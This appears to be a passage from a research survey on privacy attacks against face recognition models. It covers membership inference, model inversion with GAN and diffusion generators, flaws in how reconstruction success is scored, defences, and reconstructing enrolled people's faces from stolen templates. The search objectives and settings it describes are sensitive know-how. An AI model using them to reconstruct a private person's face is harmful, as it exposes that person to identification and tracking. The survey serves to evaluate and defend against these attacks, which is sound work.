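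A person testing whether a company trained on her face will usually learn little from a negative result. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the general point that a negative score does not prove that the developer left an example out. A positive result is useful when there was already good reason to suspect the company, for instance because it is known to have used a collection that probably includes her.

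A positive result for a single photo can also come from a close copy of it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a model's response to one record cannot be separated from its response to close copies, so a positive score is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. Portraits of famous people circulate in many crops and sizes. Wu and colleagues found 384 LFW pictures with a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, although different teams had built the two collections. A photographer's picture could score highly because the developers trained on a newspaper's copy of it.

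A regulator is in a better position because it can test many people at once. If it suspects that a developer used a particular collection, it can compare the scores of 50 people from that collection with those of 50 similar people whose photos the developer cannot have used. At an AUC of 0.71, the test would individually flag only about three of the 50 members. But the members' average score would be 0.78 standard deviations higher, and chance alone would typically shift the gap by only about 0.2. The regulator could therefore be fairly confident that the developer had used the collection, but not that any particular person in it was in the training set.

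Confidence in the result depends on how closely the people in the training set match the people they are compared with. A difference in pose or image quality between the two groups can have as large an effect as training, and averaging over more people makes a difference caused by poor matching look as certain as one caused by training. The easiest way to get a matched comparison group is for the developer to set aside some people from every source before training and record who they were.

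A regulator who can obtain such a record, or the known training photos that MINT needs, could presumably ask for the full list of people in the training set. The list would show directly whether a person was included, and the test would serve to check whether the list was complete. Developers could also obstruct the test. DeAlcala and colleagues acknowledge that developers could design training methods that conceal the use of particular data, and a service that answers only "match" or "no match" withholds the scores that FACE-AUDITOR relies on.

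## Rebuilding training faces from a trained model

In model inversion, an attacker who has a trained model, and perhaps a name, tries to produce a picture of someone in its training data. Unlike a membership test, this does not require starting with a photo of the person.

### The first reconstructed faces

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) applied model inversion to faces. Fredrikson and others had earlier used it to infer patients' genetic markers from a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In the 2015 attack, the attacker knows a person's name and can query a recognition service that returns a confidence score for each name on its list.

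Researchers trained three small networks on black-and-white photos of 40 people, using seven photos of each person and holding back three. To reconstruct a face, they started from a blank image and calculated how changing each pixel would affect the network's score for a chosen person. They then changed all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeated both steps until it stopped improving.

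Fredrikson and colleagues did this for all 40 people, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare each result with five photos. The workers could pick one of the photos or answer that the person was not among them. The target's photo had been held back from training, so workers had to recognise the person rather than match a picture. For the simplest network, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the target was among the five. Guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time. A group of "skilled" workers came close to 95%, but the researchers had selected them partly for their accuracy, so that figure overstates the method's success.

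The simplest network gave the clearest faces because it had no hidden layers. It held one weight per pixel for each person, so those weights already formed a rough picture. The two networks with hidden layers gave a faint outline or a blur, although workers still identified the person at least twice as often as they would have by guessing. An attacker who could only submit pictures and read the scores would have needed 50 to 80 days per face for these two networks, compared with about a minute for the simplest one.

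### Searching only among realistic faces

The pixel search fails on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three of them in *The Secret Revealer* and got meaningless patterns, which the networks still assigned to the intended person. The vast majority of pixel arrangements that earn a high score do not resemble a face.

Their solution was to search only among realistic faces. They first trained a generative adversarial network on public photos of other people. Such a network has two parts: a generator, which turns a list of numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Training them against each other teaches the generator to produce convincing faces. The attacker then leaves the generator as it is and adjusts only the list of numbers, w, to make this quantity as small as possible:

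−log P(person | G(w)) + λ·R(w)

G(w) is the generated face, and P is the probability that the attacked model assigns to the chosen person given that face. R is the realism term, which is small when the discriminator classifies the face as real, and λ is the weight on R.

The two terms correspond to the two factors in Bayes' rule:

P(face | person) ∝ P(person | face) × P(face)

The attacker wants the face that is most probable for the chosen person, which is the one that maximises P(person | face) × P(face). The attacked model computes P(person | face) for any picture. It does not provide P(face), which describes what faces look like in general, so the attacker estimates that from public photos. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which the realism term roughly approximates −log P(face).

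Zhang and colleagues tested the model alone, public photos alone, and then both together. They trained the target networks on 30,000 photos of 1,000 celebrities and the generator on public photos of other celebrities. They measured attack accuracy, the share of reconstructed faces that a separate face classifier assigns to the intended person. The pixel search, which uses only the model, scored 0%, as did faces made from public photos alone. The full method scored between 28% and 46%, depending on the network, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Since the public photos showed none of the 1,000 people, the information that identified them must have come from the model.

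Some of that information concerned general traits. The reconstructed faces matched the real person on sex 74% of the time and on whether they wore glasses 90% of the time. Faces made from public photos alone matched on sex 51% of the time and on glasses 78% of the time.

The trained model's contribution is harder to separate from that of public photos when the attacker has a damaged photo of the target. With the middle of the face covered, attack accuracy rose to 82% for the best network, but public photos alone gave 34% because the uncovered part of the picture already helped identify the person.

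Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their definitions, the more a model's accuracy depends on a person's features, the more closely an attacker can infer those features from the model. In their experiments, models trained with more photos per person or with dropout, which reduces overfitting, were generally easier to attack. Preventing overfitting therefore does not prevent model inversion, because the attacker recovers the general appearance that the model needs to recognise the person.

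### Using a ready-made face generator

In that experiment the public photos and the training photos came from the same collection, but a real attacker would probably have public photos of a different kind. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) used an existing generator trained on Flickr portraits, which show the whole head and a background, to attack models trained on tightly cropped photos of actors and other celebrities. With this generator, their attack accuracy was 93% to 95% for models of actors and 73% to 83% for models of a broader set of celebrities. To compare their method with earlier ones, they trained new generators on a slightly cropped version of the Flickr portraits. In that test their method reached 88%, compared with 13% for Zhang and colleagues' method.

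Part of the improvement came from dropping the realism term, which favours pictures like those the generator was trained on and so pulls the search away from the target's photos. Even without the term, the generator can produce little except faces. Putting it back lowered attack accuracy on one network from 94% to 79%.

Struppek and colleagues also replaced −log P with a measure of distance whose gradient does not fade at high scores. The gradient of −log P with respect to the model's score is proportional to 1 − P, so it fades as the model becomes confident. If the search starts from a face quite unlike the actor's, small changes may raise P almost to 1, and the search then stops with the wrong face. Going back to −log P lowered the attack's accuracy from 94% to 76%.

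Even then, some results were wrong. Struppek and colleagues show three faces that look nothing like the intended person and differ strongly from each other, although the model gave each a score close to 1. To filter out such errors, they cropped and resized each result at random many times and kept those whose score stayed high. For the three wrong faces, the average score fell almost to 0.

The choice of public pictures still matters. With a generator trained on faces from works of art, accuracy fell to 73–80% for models of actors and 31–40% for models of a broader set of celebrities. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, reduced this dependence by adjusting the numbers that pass between the generator's layers as well as its inputs. The early layers mainly set pose and face shape, and the later ones set details such as whether the eyes are open. This search can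 produce faces that the inputs alone would not give, so Qiu and colleagues limited how far it could stray to keep the faces realistic.

### A likeness, seldom a photograph

These methods produce a likeness of a person, but rarely a copy of a training photo. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a "phantom sketch artist" and say they do not aim to recreate the original photos. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that covers work up to 2026, lists 19 attacks on image classifiers and face models. Seventeen produce a typical image of a category or a likeness of a person. The other two use the model's answer to rebuild a picture that someone submitted to it.

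Much of the detail in such a picture is invented. Struppek and colleagues' images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, far larger than the photos used to train the models, so skin texture, clothing and background must come from the generator. An observer cannot tell by looking which parts of the face came from the trained model.

A model may store only part of a person's appearance. To distinguish that person from others in a group, it needs a combination of features that nobody else in the group has, and it may learn little about the rest of the face. Struppek and colleagues found that earlier attacks often recovered little more than a pair of glasses or a beard. A larger group should require the model to learn more features, since more people share any given combination.

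The distinction between reconstructing a person's likeness and reconstructing a particular photo is weaker when the training set has few photos of that person. If the only photo is a childhood portrait, the model's representation of the person is based mostly on that portrait, and a reconstruction could show what they looked like at that age.

### When a likeness is a privacy loss

Fredrikson and colleagues' attacker knows a person's name and tries to reconstruct their face from the model. For a celebrity the attack achieves nothing, because a web search gives better pictures. It matters for someone the attacker knows only by name, such as an employee in a company's access system or a private person in a collection of Flickr photos. The reconstructed likeness could let a stranger recognise that person in the street.

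Large training sets usually label people by number, so an attacker without the list of names gets only a face and a number. If the likeness is good enough, a face search engine could still reveal the person's name. The attacker would then also know that the person was in the training data, which could be sensitive if the photos came from a clinic or a police file.

Errors are more dangerous when the attacker starts with a number instead of a name, because the attacker doesn't know whom the picture is supposed to show. A search using a wrong face may find an innocent lookalike, and the attacked model's high score will seem to confirm the match. When the attacker already has a good photo of the person, reconstruction adds little, and it is more useful to find out whether the person was in the training set.

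### Attacking a model without its head

All of these attacks on deep networks need the classification head, because its column for the chosen person gives the direction in which the generated face's embedding should point.

Huang and colleagues, in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers*, tried to attack a model without using its classification layer. They trained the target model on about a quarter of a collection of 5.8 million photos of 85,000 celebrities. Their detector uses averages stored in the network to judge whether a photo was used in training. It was right 87% of the time on a mix of training photos and other photos from the same collection.

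To reconstruct faces, the researchers generated a large batch of pictures, kept those the detector rated most likely to be training photos, and adjusted them to raise that rating further. They could not choose whose face to reconstruct. After the search, they used the head to find which person in the training data each face most resembled, and checked the match with a separate judge.

| What the attacker used | Judge agrees on the person | Person among the judge's top five |
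|---|---|---|
| Generated faces before the search | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| The same faces after the search, without the head | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Plug & Play attack with the head | 25.0% | 48.0% |

The first row is the most informative. Any generated face will resemble someone among tens of thousands of people, and two face models will sometimes agree on who it is, so about 7% agreement can occur without a leak. The search added less than three percentage points. It also barely reduced the average distance from the generated faces to the nearest photo of the matched person, from 1.51 to 1.48. With the head, the attack reached an average distance of 0.62.

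Even a detector that works 87% of the time estimates only whether a picture resembles training photos in general, so raising a picture's rating does not steer the search towards any one person. The method also needs the network's stored averages, so it does not work through a service that returns only embeddings or scores.

Huang and colleagues show generated faces that closely resemble real training photos. As a last step, they match each generated face to the closest training photo and keep the closest tenth of the pairs. An attacker without the training photos could not do this, and would not know which of the faces belonged to real people.

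### Combining several models

Several models may be trained on the same person's photos, for example when a company releases new versions of its software or when the person belongs to several organisations. *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion* (Wang and Kurz, 2021) showed that an attacker can combine such models to reconstruct training faces. Networks trained on the same people rely on different parts of the face, so an image that all of them recognise as the same person has to match more of that person's face.

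Wang and Kurz trained five classifiers on 100 people each, with ten people common to all five groups, and tried to reconstruct the faces of those ten. Attack accuracy was 68.3% with one classifier and 89.4% with five. The five-classifier attack also used two extra terms in its objective, so the additional classifiers do not account for all of the 21-point gain.

The reconstructions became easier to identify without becoming much more like particular photos. The average distance to the nearest training photo fell by more than a third when measured with the face classifier used as the judge, but by only 3% when measured with a network trained on pictures of everyday objects, which responds to general resemblance between images.

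Wang and Kurz showed that an attacker can feed the same pictures to two classifiers and compare the outputs to find which entries belong to the same person, even if the classifiers list people in different orders. They also obtained coarse but recognisable features without any public photos, which is further evidence that the models hold information about the people themselves.

Successive versions of one model can also help an attacker. On handwritten digits, attack accuracy rose from 90% to 95% when the attack used four snapshots of a classifier from different stages of training instead of one. Wen and colleagues describe another attack that compares a model's outputs before and after an update to rebuild the examples added in the update.

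### Laboratory models and deployed systems

In the successful experiments, the attacked model chooses among a short, fixed list of people and still has its classification head, and the attacker has all its weights. Eight of the ten reconstruction attacks that Wen and colleagues compared need full access to the model. These conditions had hardly changed by October 2026, when *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* tested the methods of Struppek and Qiu on 100 celebrities, using a generator trained on Flickr portraits of other people.

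| Study | People in the attacked model | What the attacker had | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | All weights, with the head | 28–46% |
| Struppek and colleagues | 530 or 1,000 | All weights, with the head | 73–95% |
| Wang and Kurz | 100 in each of five models | All weights of five models, with heads | 89% |
| Huang and colleagues | Up to 85,000 | All weights, with the head | 25% |
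| Huang and colleagues | Up to 85,000 | All weights, without the head | 10% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each study used its own judge, and choosing among 85,000 people is much harder than choosing among 530. Researchers disagree about whether high attack accuracy means that private information has leaked.

A deployed recogniser usually differs on all three conditions, because the supplier has discarded the head and outsiders see at most a similarity score or a match decision. Struppek and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a thief who takes the face recognition model from a phone and extracts the owner's appearance. Their method needs a model output for the owner, and a phone that recognises its owner by comparing embeddings has none. The phone instead stores the owner's face as a template, and rebuilding the face from that template is a different attack.

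Some services resemble the laboratory setup. When Fredrikson and colleagues wrote, several companies let customers upload photos labelled with names and get a model that returned a confidence score for each name. In such a system, the people enrolled are the same people whose photos trained the model. Zhou and colleagues describe later attacks that need only those scores, or even just the predicted label, though they require many more queries. A small organisation that trains a classifier on its own staff and lets outsiders query it is therefore more exposed than a supplier whose model was trained on millions of strangers.

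None of the models in the table were trained on as many as 100,000 people. There is no obvious reason why publishing or leaking the head of a model trained on that many people would be less dangerous, since the head still has a column for every person, and each column has to separate that person from more neighbours. Huang and colleagues reached 25% with the head, well below the results on small models. This may mean that the danger does shrink with scale, but it may also reflect the judge's harder task.

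An attacker who has only the backbone depends on the model treating people in the training set differently from everyone else. Öztürk and Marcel found that the difference in how tightly people's photos cluster was weak at 100,000 people. Huang and colleagues' detector used a strong difference, but it still gave them little to reconstruct from. Researchers could measure how much a large backbone leaks by training it twice, with and without a chosen group of people, and running the search without the head on both versions. The leak would be how much more often the search produced likenesses of the group from the version trained on them.

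## Whether reported reconstruction rates measure real leakage

Reconstruction studies measure attack accuracy with a second neural network, usually without anyone comparing the reconstructed faces with real photos. Two research groups have recently found problems with this score. One found that it counts many faces that do not look like the person, which makes the score too high. The other found that researchers often run the attack with poorly suited settings, so the score comes out too low.

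### How the standard score works

Zhang and colleagues introduced attack accuracy along with their face-generator attack. They argued that the judge had to be a different network from the attacked one, because a reconstruction may contain features that suit only the attacked network. Results from the pixel search supported this, since the attacked networks classified its meaningless patterns as the target people but the judge almost never did. The judge also has to be able to recognise the people in question, so they trained it first on a large celebrity collection and then on the 1,000 people in the attacked model's training set. It identified those 1,000 people correctly 96% of the time.

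Later studies mostly did the same. Struppek and colleagues trained their evaluation classifier, an Inception-v3 model, on the attacked model's training photos. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) used the same kind of evaluation classifier as Zhang and colleagues and measured realism only on the pictures it counted as successful, so the classifier's errors affected both the success rate and the realism score.

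The design has two weaknesses. The judge must pick a name from its list for every picture, even a picture of nobody on the list. It was also trained for the same task on the same photos as the attacked model, so the two networks may make the same mistakes. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warned that model inversion could produce images unlike the real data, because a deep network confidently classifies large regions of possible images that contain no real examples. Struppek and colleagues found such false successes among their own results and called for measures that include human judgement.

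### Evidence that the score is too high

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, replaced the judge with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can answer questions about images. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photos of the intended person and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no.

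They rescored 27 combinations of attack, attacked model and generator. Four included a defence, and one concerned dog breeds instead of faces. The table gives five of the face results. LOMMA and KEDMI are further attacks that search through a face generator. KEDMI comes from *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*.

| Attack and target | Pictures used to train the generator | Standard judge | Gemini |
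|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, 530 celebrities | Flickr portraits | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| Qiu and colleagues' method, 530 celebrities | Flickr portraits | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| Qiu and colleagues' method, 530 celebrities | Faces in art | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| LOMMA, 1,000 celebrities | Other people from the same collection | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| KEDMI, 1,000 celebrities | Flickr portraits | 42.47% | 38.07% |

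Gemini accepted fewer than 80% of the reconstructed faces for every combination, although three repeat runs of the LOMMA test averaged 80.73%. In attacks on the models of 1,000 celebrities, it accepted 66% to 80% of the faces when the generator was trained on pictures from the same collection, and 36% to 55% when it was trained on Flickr portraits. A real attacker is more likely to have to train the generator on a different collection, as in the Flickr tests.

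Ho and colleagues attribute the false successes to a kind of adversarial example, an input optimised to mislead a network. The reconstructed picture plainly shows someone else, but the network still identifies it as the target. In the more familiar kind, changes to a photo that are too small for people to notice make the network misidentify the person in it.

The standard evaluation model assigned 89.04% of failed reconstructions from the Plug & Play attack to the intended person. When given an equal number of real Flickr faces, each paired with a random name from the list, it assigned 0.94% to the paired name. An evaluation model with a different architecture assigned 73.95% of the failed reconstructions to the intended person and 0.22% of the Flickr faces to the paired name.

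The experiment shows that the judge does not accept just any face, but the failed reconstructions may still contain cues that people can see. The search may have given a face the actor's age, jaw and eyebrows without making it look like the same man, and a judge that must choose among 530 names would then choose his. Random Flickr faces have not been adjusted to share the actor's features, so real lookalikes of each actor would make a fairer comparison.

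### How far to trust Gemini

On real photos of the 530 celebrities, Gemini accepted 93.84% of genuine matches and 4.41% of pairs showing different people. It was less reliable on reconstructions. Ho and colleagues had four people label each of 300 reconstructed faces and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini's percentages imply that it accepted 59 of the 62 faces in which people saw the intended person and 35 (about 23%) of the 153 in which they did not.

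These error rates allow a rough correction:

true rate = (Gemini's rate − false acceptances) / (correct acceptances − false acceptances)

For the Plug & Play result, the correction gives (0.284 − 0.229) / (0.952 − 0.229), or about 8%. With the error rates for real photos, it gives about 27%. The LOMMA result barely changes, from 80% to 79%. The labelled faces came from ten different setups, so the correction for any one of them is uncertain, but both figures for Plug & Play are far below 91%.

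The standard judge also does better when measured against human labels than against Gemini's. In another comparison with human judgement, the standard judge accepted 43.70% of the faces that people rejected, and Gemini accepted 15.13%. With Gemini's answers as the reference, the standard judge's error rate was above 43.70% in 21 of the 22 face setups without a defence, and 90.09% for the Plug & Play result. The samples may differ, but the overstatement could be smaller than the table suggests.

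Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked openly available multimodal models whether two photos showed the same person. The best averaged 81.1% across six tests, where guessing gives 50%, while a dedicated face recognition model averaged 97.3%. On photos taken 30 years apart, they scored 66.0% and 98.3% respectively. The multimodal model's accuracy was 77% for white people and 60% for Black people. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found high error rates, which fell when the models had more photos of each person.

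Neither benchmark tested Gemini, which did much better on Ho and colleagues' real photos and had four reference pictures to compare. However, those photos show well-known actors, whom a general model may recognise from the web, so Gemini could do worse on private people. The wording of the question also affected the results somewhat. Three wordings gave an average of 29.19% for the Plug & Play result, with a standard deviation of 3.21 points. Gemini 2.5, a newer version of the model, gave 29.08%.

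### Evidence that the attacks are too weak

Attack accuracy also depends on how well the attacker has set up the search. Researchers have proposed several ways to train a model so that attackers find its faces harder to reconstruct:

- **MID** adds a training penalty for carrying unnecessary information about the photo through the network.
- **BiDO** penalises statistical dependence between the photo and the internal layers, and rewards dependence between those layers and the correct name.
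- **TL-DMI** starts from a network trained on public pictures and trains only its deeper layers on the private photos.
- **Negative label smoothing** makes the model systematically overconfident, which disrupts the gradients that guide the attacker's search.
- **Trap-MID** plants a hidden trigger pattern for each person, so that the search heads for the trigger instead of the face.

Researchers usually test such defences with the Plug & Play attack at its published settings. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Shailen Smith, Rasmus Torp and Adam Breuer changed two of those settings. They made the search steps ten times larger and replaced the quantity the search minimises. One replacement was the older −log P, whose gradient fades as P, the model's probability for the chosen person, approaches 1. The other has a gradient proportional to about 1.05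 − P, which never reaches zero. They kept the generator and the attacked model the same.

On a 152-layer network trained on the 530 celebrities, the adapted attack raised attack accuracy from 10.5% to 69.2% against negative label smoothing, from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID, and from 82.3% to 96.9% with no defence. It did better in 25 of 26 pairings of a training method with one of two celebrity collections. Struppek and colleagues, who had also proposed negative label smoothing as a defence, had tested −log P and larger steps separately but not together.

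The reconstructions also moved closer to real photos of the person, which suggests that the rise does not just consist of more false successes. Against negative label smoothing, the distance between each reconstruction and the nearest real photo, as measured by the ready-made face recognition model FaceNet, fell from 1.217 to 0.796. That is slightly below the 0.806 that the published attack achieved on the undefended model.

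The same changes helped less in other tests. For a model trained with negative label smoothing on the other celebrity collection, attack accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. When Smith and colleagues adapted Qiu and colleagues' method in the same way, it improved against only three of 13 models, although accuracy against one of those, trained with negative label smoothing, rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. An attacker has to look for settings that suit each defence, and the settings tried so far may not be the best.

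### The same pictures under a different judge

Smith and colleagues also used adversarial training to produce a second Inception-v3 judge. In this method, the developer slightly alters each training photo in the way that most misleads the network, then trains the network to give the correct name anyway. The network learns to rely less on faint pixel patterns and more on visible structure.

Smith and colleagues scored the same saved pictures with both judges. Changing only the judge raised measured attack accuracy from 43.0% to 90.1% for an attacked model that had itself undergone adversarial training, and lowered it from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model. They treat neither judge as correct.

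| Training method of the attacked model | Published attack, standard judge | Published attack, adversarially trained judge | Best attack, standard judge | Best attack, adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| MID | 39.1% | 21.9% | 59.0% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 49.4% | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 13.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 6.9% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
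| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| Adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 96.0% |

The defences still help after the attacker adapts, but much less than the published tests suggested. TL-DMI and MID remained the most effective, while attacks on models defended by Trap-MID worked nearly as well as attacks on undefended models.

### A trade-off with resistance to adversarial examples

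The same three researchers had earlier proposed a reason why some models leak less than others. A network can recognise people by features that humans also see, such as the shape of a nose, or by faint pixel patterns that humans don't notice but that differ reliably between people. Small changes to the pixels easily disturb these patterns, so a network that relies on them is easy to mislead. The patterns also give an attacker little to turn into a recognisable face. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) therefore predicted in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* that the models that leak least would be the easiest to mislead.

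They measured robust accuracy, R(ε), the share of test photos that a model still identifies after the most damaging change of at most ε to each pixel. The changes were tiny. An ε of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. They then fitted this equation:

logit(attack accuracy) = β₀ + β₁·A + β₂·R(0.0025) + β₃·R(0.0005) + β₄·R(0.00001)

A is the model's ordinary accuracy, and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) keeps the predicted attack accuracy between 0 and 1. On 18 models, each with no defence or with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, the fit was 0.952, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing once the equation included robust accuracy. However, the equation has five fitted numbers for 18 models, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Torp and colleagues said that the equation would not cover defences such as negative label smoothing, which work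 by disrupting the attacker's gradients.

Torp and colleagues found stronger experimental evidence that relying on faint patterns causes the reduction. They trained a random half of ten networks to rely on such patterns. At each step they altered a photo just enough for the network to mistake it for another person, then trained the network to give that person's name. Attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. In Smith and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way identified ordinary photos almost as well as an undefended one (94.1% against 94.3%). On photos altered to fool it, at an ε of 0.0005, its accuracy was zero, compared with 85.3% for the undefended model. Hiding training faces this way therefore makes a model much easier to fool, which is a poor trade-off for a system that controls a door.

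In another experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names on the training photos, so that a network could learn them only by rote. The network learned 99.6% of them, but the attack recovered nothing close to the real faces. Memorising which name goes with which photo, the kind of memorisation that Feldman defined, therefore does not by itself expose what a person looks like.

They also deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photo before training. Attack accuracy was 59.2%, close to the 63.4% against an ordinary model of similar accuracy. The remaining pixels evidently contained enough information to identify the person, and the generator filled in the rest. This fits the earlier finding that these attacks produce a likeness of the person rather than a copy of a training photo.

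The trade-off held only loosely outside the first 18 models. When Smith and colleagues applied the published equation to 32 models with other defences or training methods, the fit dropped from 0.952 to 0.317, and the typical error rose from 5 to 34 percentage points. They then fitted it again to 16 models of the original kinds, and tested it on the 32 others with different attacks and judges:

| How they measured leakage | Fit on the 32 other models | Typical error |
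|---|---|---|
| Published attack, standard judge | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Best attack, standard judge | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Published attack, adversarially trained judge | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Best attack, adversarially trained judge | 0.740 | 16 points |

Better measurement brought the exceptions closer to the rule, which suggests that some defences had only appeared to be exceptions. But the typical error of 16 points is too large for a robustness test to replace an actual attack. Individual terms were also unstable, with the weight on R(0.00001) changing from +4.4 in the original equation to −1.2 after refitting to the published attack and standard judge. All the models came from the same two celebrity collections and two network designs, so the 32 models tested the rule on new defences but not on new kinds of data.

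### How both findings can be true

Ho and colleagues found errors in the judging, and Smith and colleagues found errors in the search as well. Both kinds of error can affect the same score. For Plug & Play attacks on undefended 152-layer networks trained on the 530 celebrities, the standard judge gave similar results in both studies, accepting 82% to 87% of the faces. The adversarially trained judge accepted 46%, and Gemini accepted 30%.

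The two errors partly cancel for this kind of model, where the published attack scored 82.3% with the standard judge and the best attack scored 76.4% with the adversarially trained judge. They do not cancel for negative label smoothing, where the corresponding figures are 10.5% and 47.6%. A study can therefore overstate the danger of an undefended model and understate the danger of a defended one, which makes the defence look better than it is.

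Ho and colleagues' scores for defended models show the same problem without any change to the attack. In tests with a 101-layer network, attack accuracy was 84.69% with no defence and 34.17% with TL-DMI according to the standard judge, but 28.68% and 25.09% according to Gemini. Most of TL-DMI's apparent benefit was a reduction in false successes. Negative label smoothing kept more of its benefit, with an attack accuracy of 10.54% according to Gemini, but nobody had yet adapted the attack to it.

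Neither group showed the faces reconstructed by adapted attacks to Gemini or to people. No one has yet measured how many of those faces a person would recognise, and Gemini and human judges could make different errors.

| Judge | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same people | Partial likenesses, and faces with cues that people cannot see | Visible likenesses from adversarially trained models, and faces in an unfamiliar style |
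| The same, with adversarial training | Partial likenesses, since it also has to choose a name | Likenesses that depend on fine detail |
| Gemini | Faces that people reject, about 23% of the time in one test | Likenesses across large age gaps or in groups on which it is less accurate |
| People | Strangers of a similar type | Likenesses that only software would match |

The last row matters because either a stranger or a face search engine could identify someone from a likeness. Human judges are the right test for recognition by strangers, and a face recognition model that has never trained on the target's data is the right test for face search. Strangers could not identify anyone from a picture that passes the standard judge but resembles nobody. The picture could still be dangerous if independent search engines also matched it to the target, and the failed reconstructions have not been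 tested for this.

### What a sound test would include

The attacker should adapt to each defence, try several methods, and report the strongest result alongside that of an equally strong attack on an undefended model. Otherwise a defence can score well just because one set of search settings fails against it.

Reconstructions should be tested with at least one face recognition model that was trained on other people and set to a threshold a real search service might use. The model should compare each reconstruction with photos that the developers held back from training. Human judges should also compare reconstructions with held-back photos. Their choices should include lookalikes and, as in Fredrikson and colleagues' test, the option to say that the person is not shown.

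Asking people only which of two pictures is closer ranks the attacks but doesn't show whether either picture is recognisable. In *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024), 20 people compared two attacks on 50 celebrities and preferred the newer attack's pictures 74.4% of the time. They would have had to choose even if neither picture was recognisable.

A test also needs a baseline for matches that occur without a leak. Researchers can score unaltered faces from the generator, as Huang and colleagues did, and check how often the judge accepts a reconstruction of one person as a different person of the same sex, age and ethnicity. The leak is the amount by which the attack's success rate exceeds those rates.

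Finally, researchers should measure the judge's errors on reconstructed faces, separately for different groups of people, because errors on real photos are a poor guide. Gemini wrongly accepted 4% of real strangers but 23% of failed reconstructions. Ho and colleagues spent only about $21 on automated judging of 71,880 pictures. Human labels cost more, but a few hundred labelled pictures are enough to estimate a judge's error rates, which researchers can then use to correct the score for the rest.

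## Rebuilding enrolled people's faces from stored templates

A thief who copies the templates from an office's face recognition system can try to turn each one back into a face. This attack, called template inversion, does not depend on memorisation, because the information about an employee's face comes from her template, which the office made from her photo when it enrolled her. The thief uses the model only to find which faces produce that template, and the model's developers may never have had a picture of her.

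In *IdDecoder*, Le and Carlsson (2023) attack only the gallery, not the training set, but they call their method "model inversion", the usual name for reconstructing training identities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same name in *DiffMI*. Leaks from the gallery and the training set coincided in Fredrikson and colleagues' 2015 experiment because the 40 people in the training photos were also the people the system recognised. A journalist or lawyer who reads that "model inversion" recovers faces over 90% of the time can easily mistake a result about stolen templates for evidence that trained models contain faces.

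### Steering a generator towards a template

The search resembles the Plug & Play attack, but it aims at the template instead of a column of the classification head. In the simplest case the thief has the template and a copy of the model that made it. Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Changing the starting noise changes the face, so they look for the change δ that maximises

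S(F(G(x + δ)), z)

Here x is the starting noise, G the generator, F the face recognition model, z the stolen template and S the cosine similarity. The program adjusts the noise step by step, much as the pixel search adjusted pixels.

If the search moves too far, the values no longer resemble random noise, and the generator produces halos and patches that can fool the attacked model without looking like the person. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the size of δ and began close to the target. They prepared 1,000 blocks of noise that reliably gave faces, picked the three whose faces best matched the template, and adjusted each for up to 100 steps. They stopped when the similarity reached 0.98 or 0.99, about the highest value they found between two real photos of the same person. Each face took 98 to 256 seconds.

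### Results on the attacked system and on others

A reconstructed face that matches the person only according to the attacked model may be an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each reconstruction with other photos of the same person, using the attacked model and three others. They used 1,000 photos of 100 people from LFW. Two of the four models, DCTDP and PartialFace, were designed to resist inversion.

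| Model that made the template | Matches according to that model | Average for the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.6% | 93.1% |
| DCTDP | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| PartialFace | 98.8% | 79.6% |
| FaceNet | 98.6% | 66.5% |

The two protected models did no better than FaceNet, the oldest of the four. FaceNet's templates may contain less of the information that the newer models use.

The precautions against artefacts made a large difference. When the team ran the same kind of search without them, starting from a single random block of noise, 99.6% of matches succeeded on ArcFace but only 61% to 75% on the other models. However, Wang and colleagues used fairly loose match thresholds, set where false matches and misses are equally common. A border agency would use a much stricter threshold.

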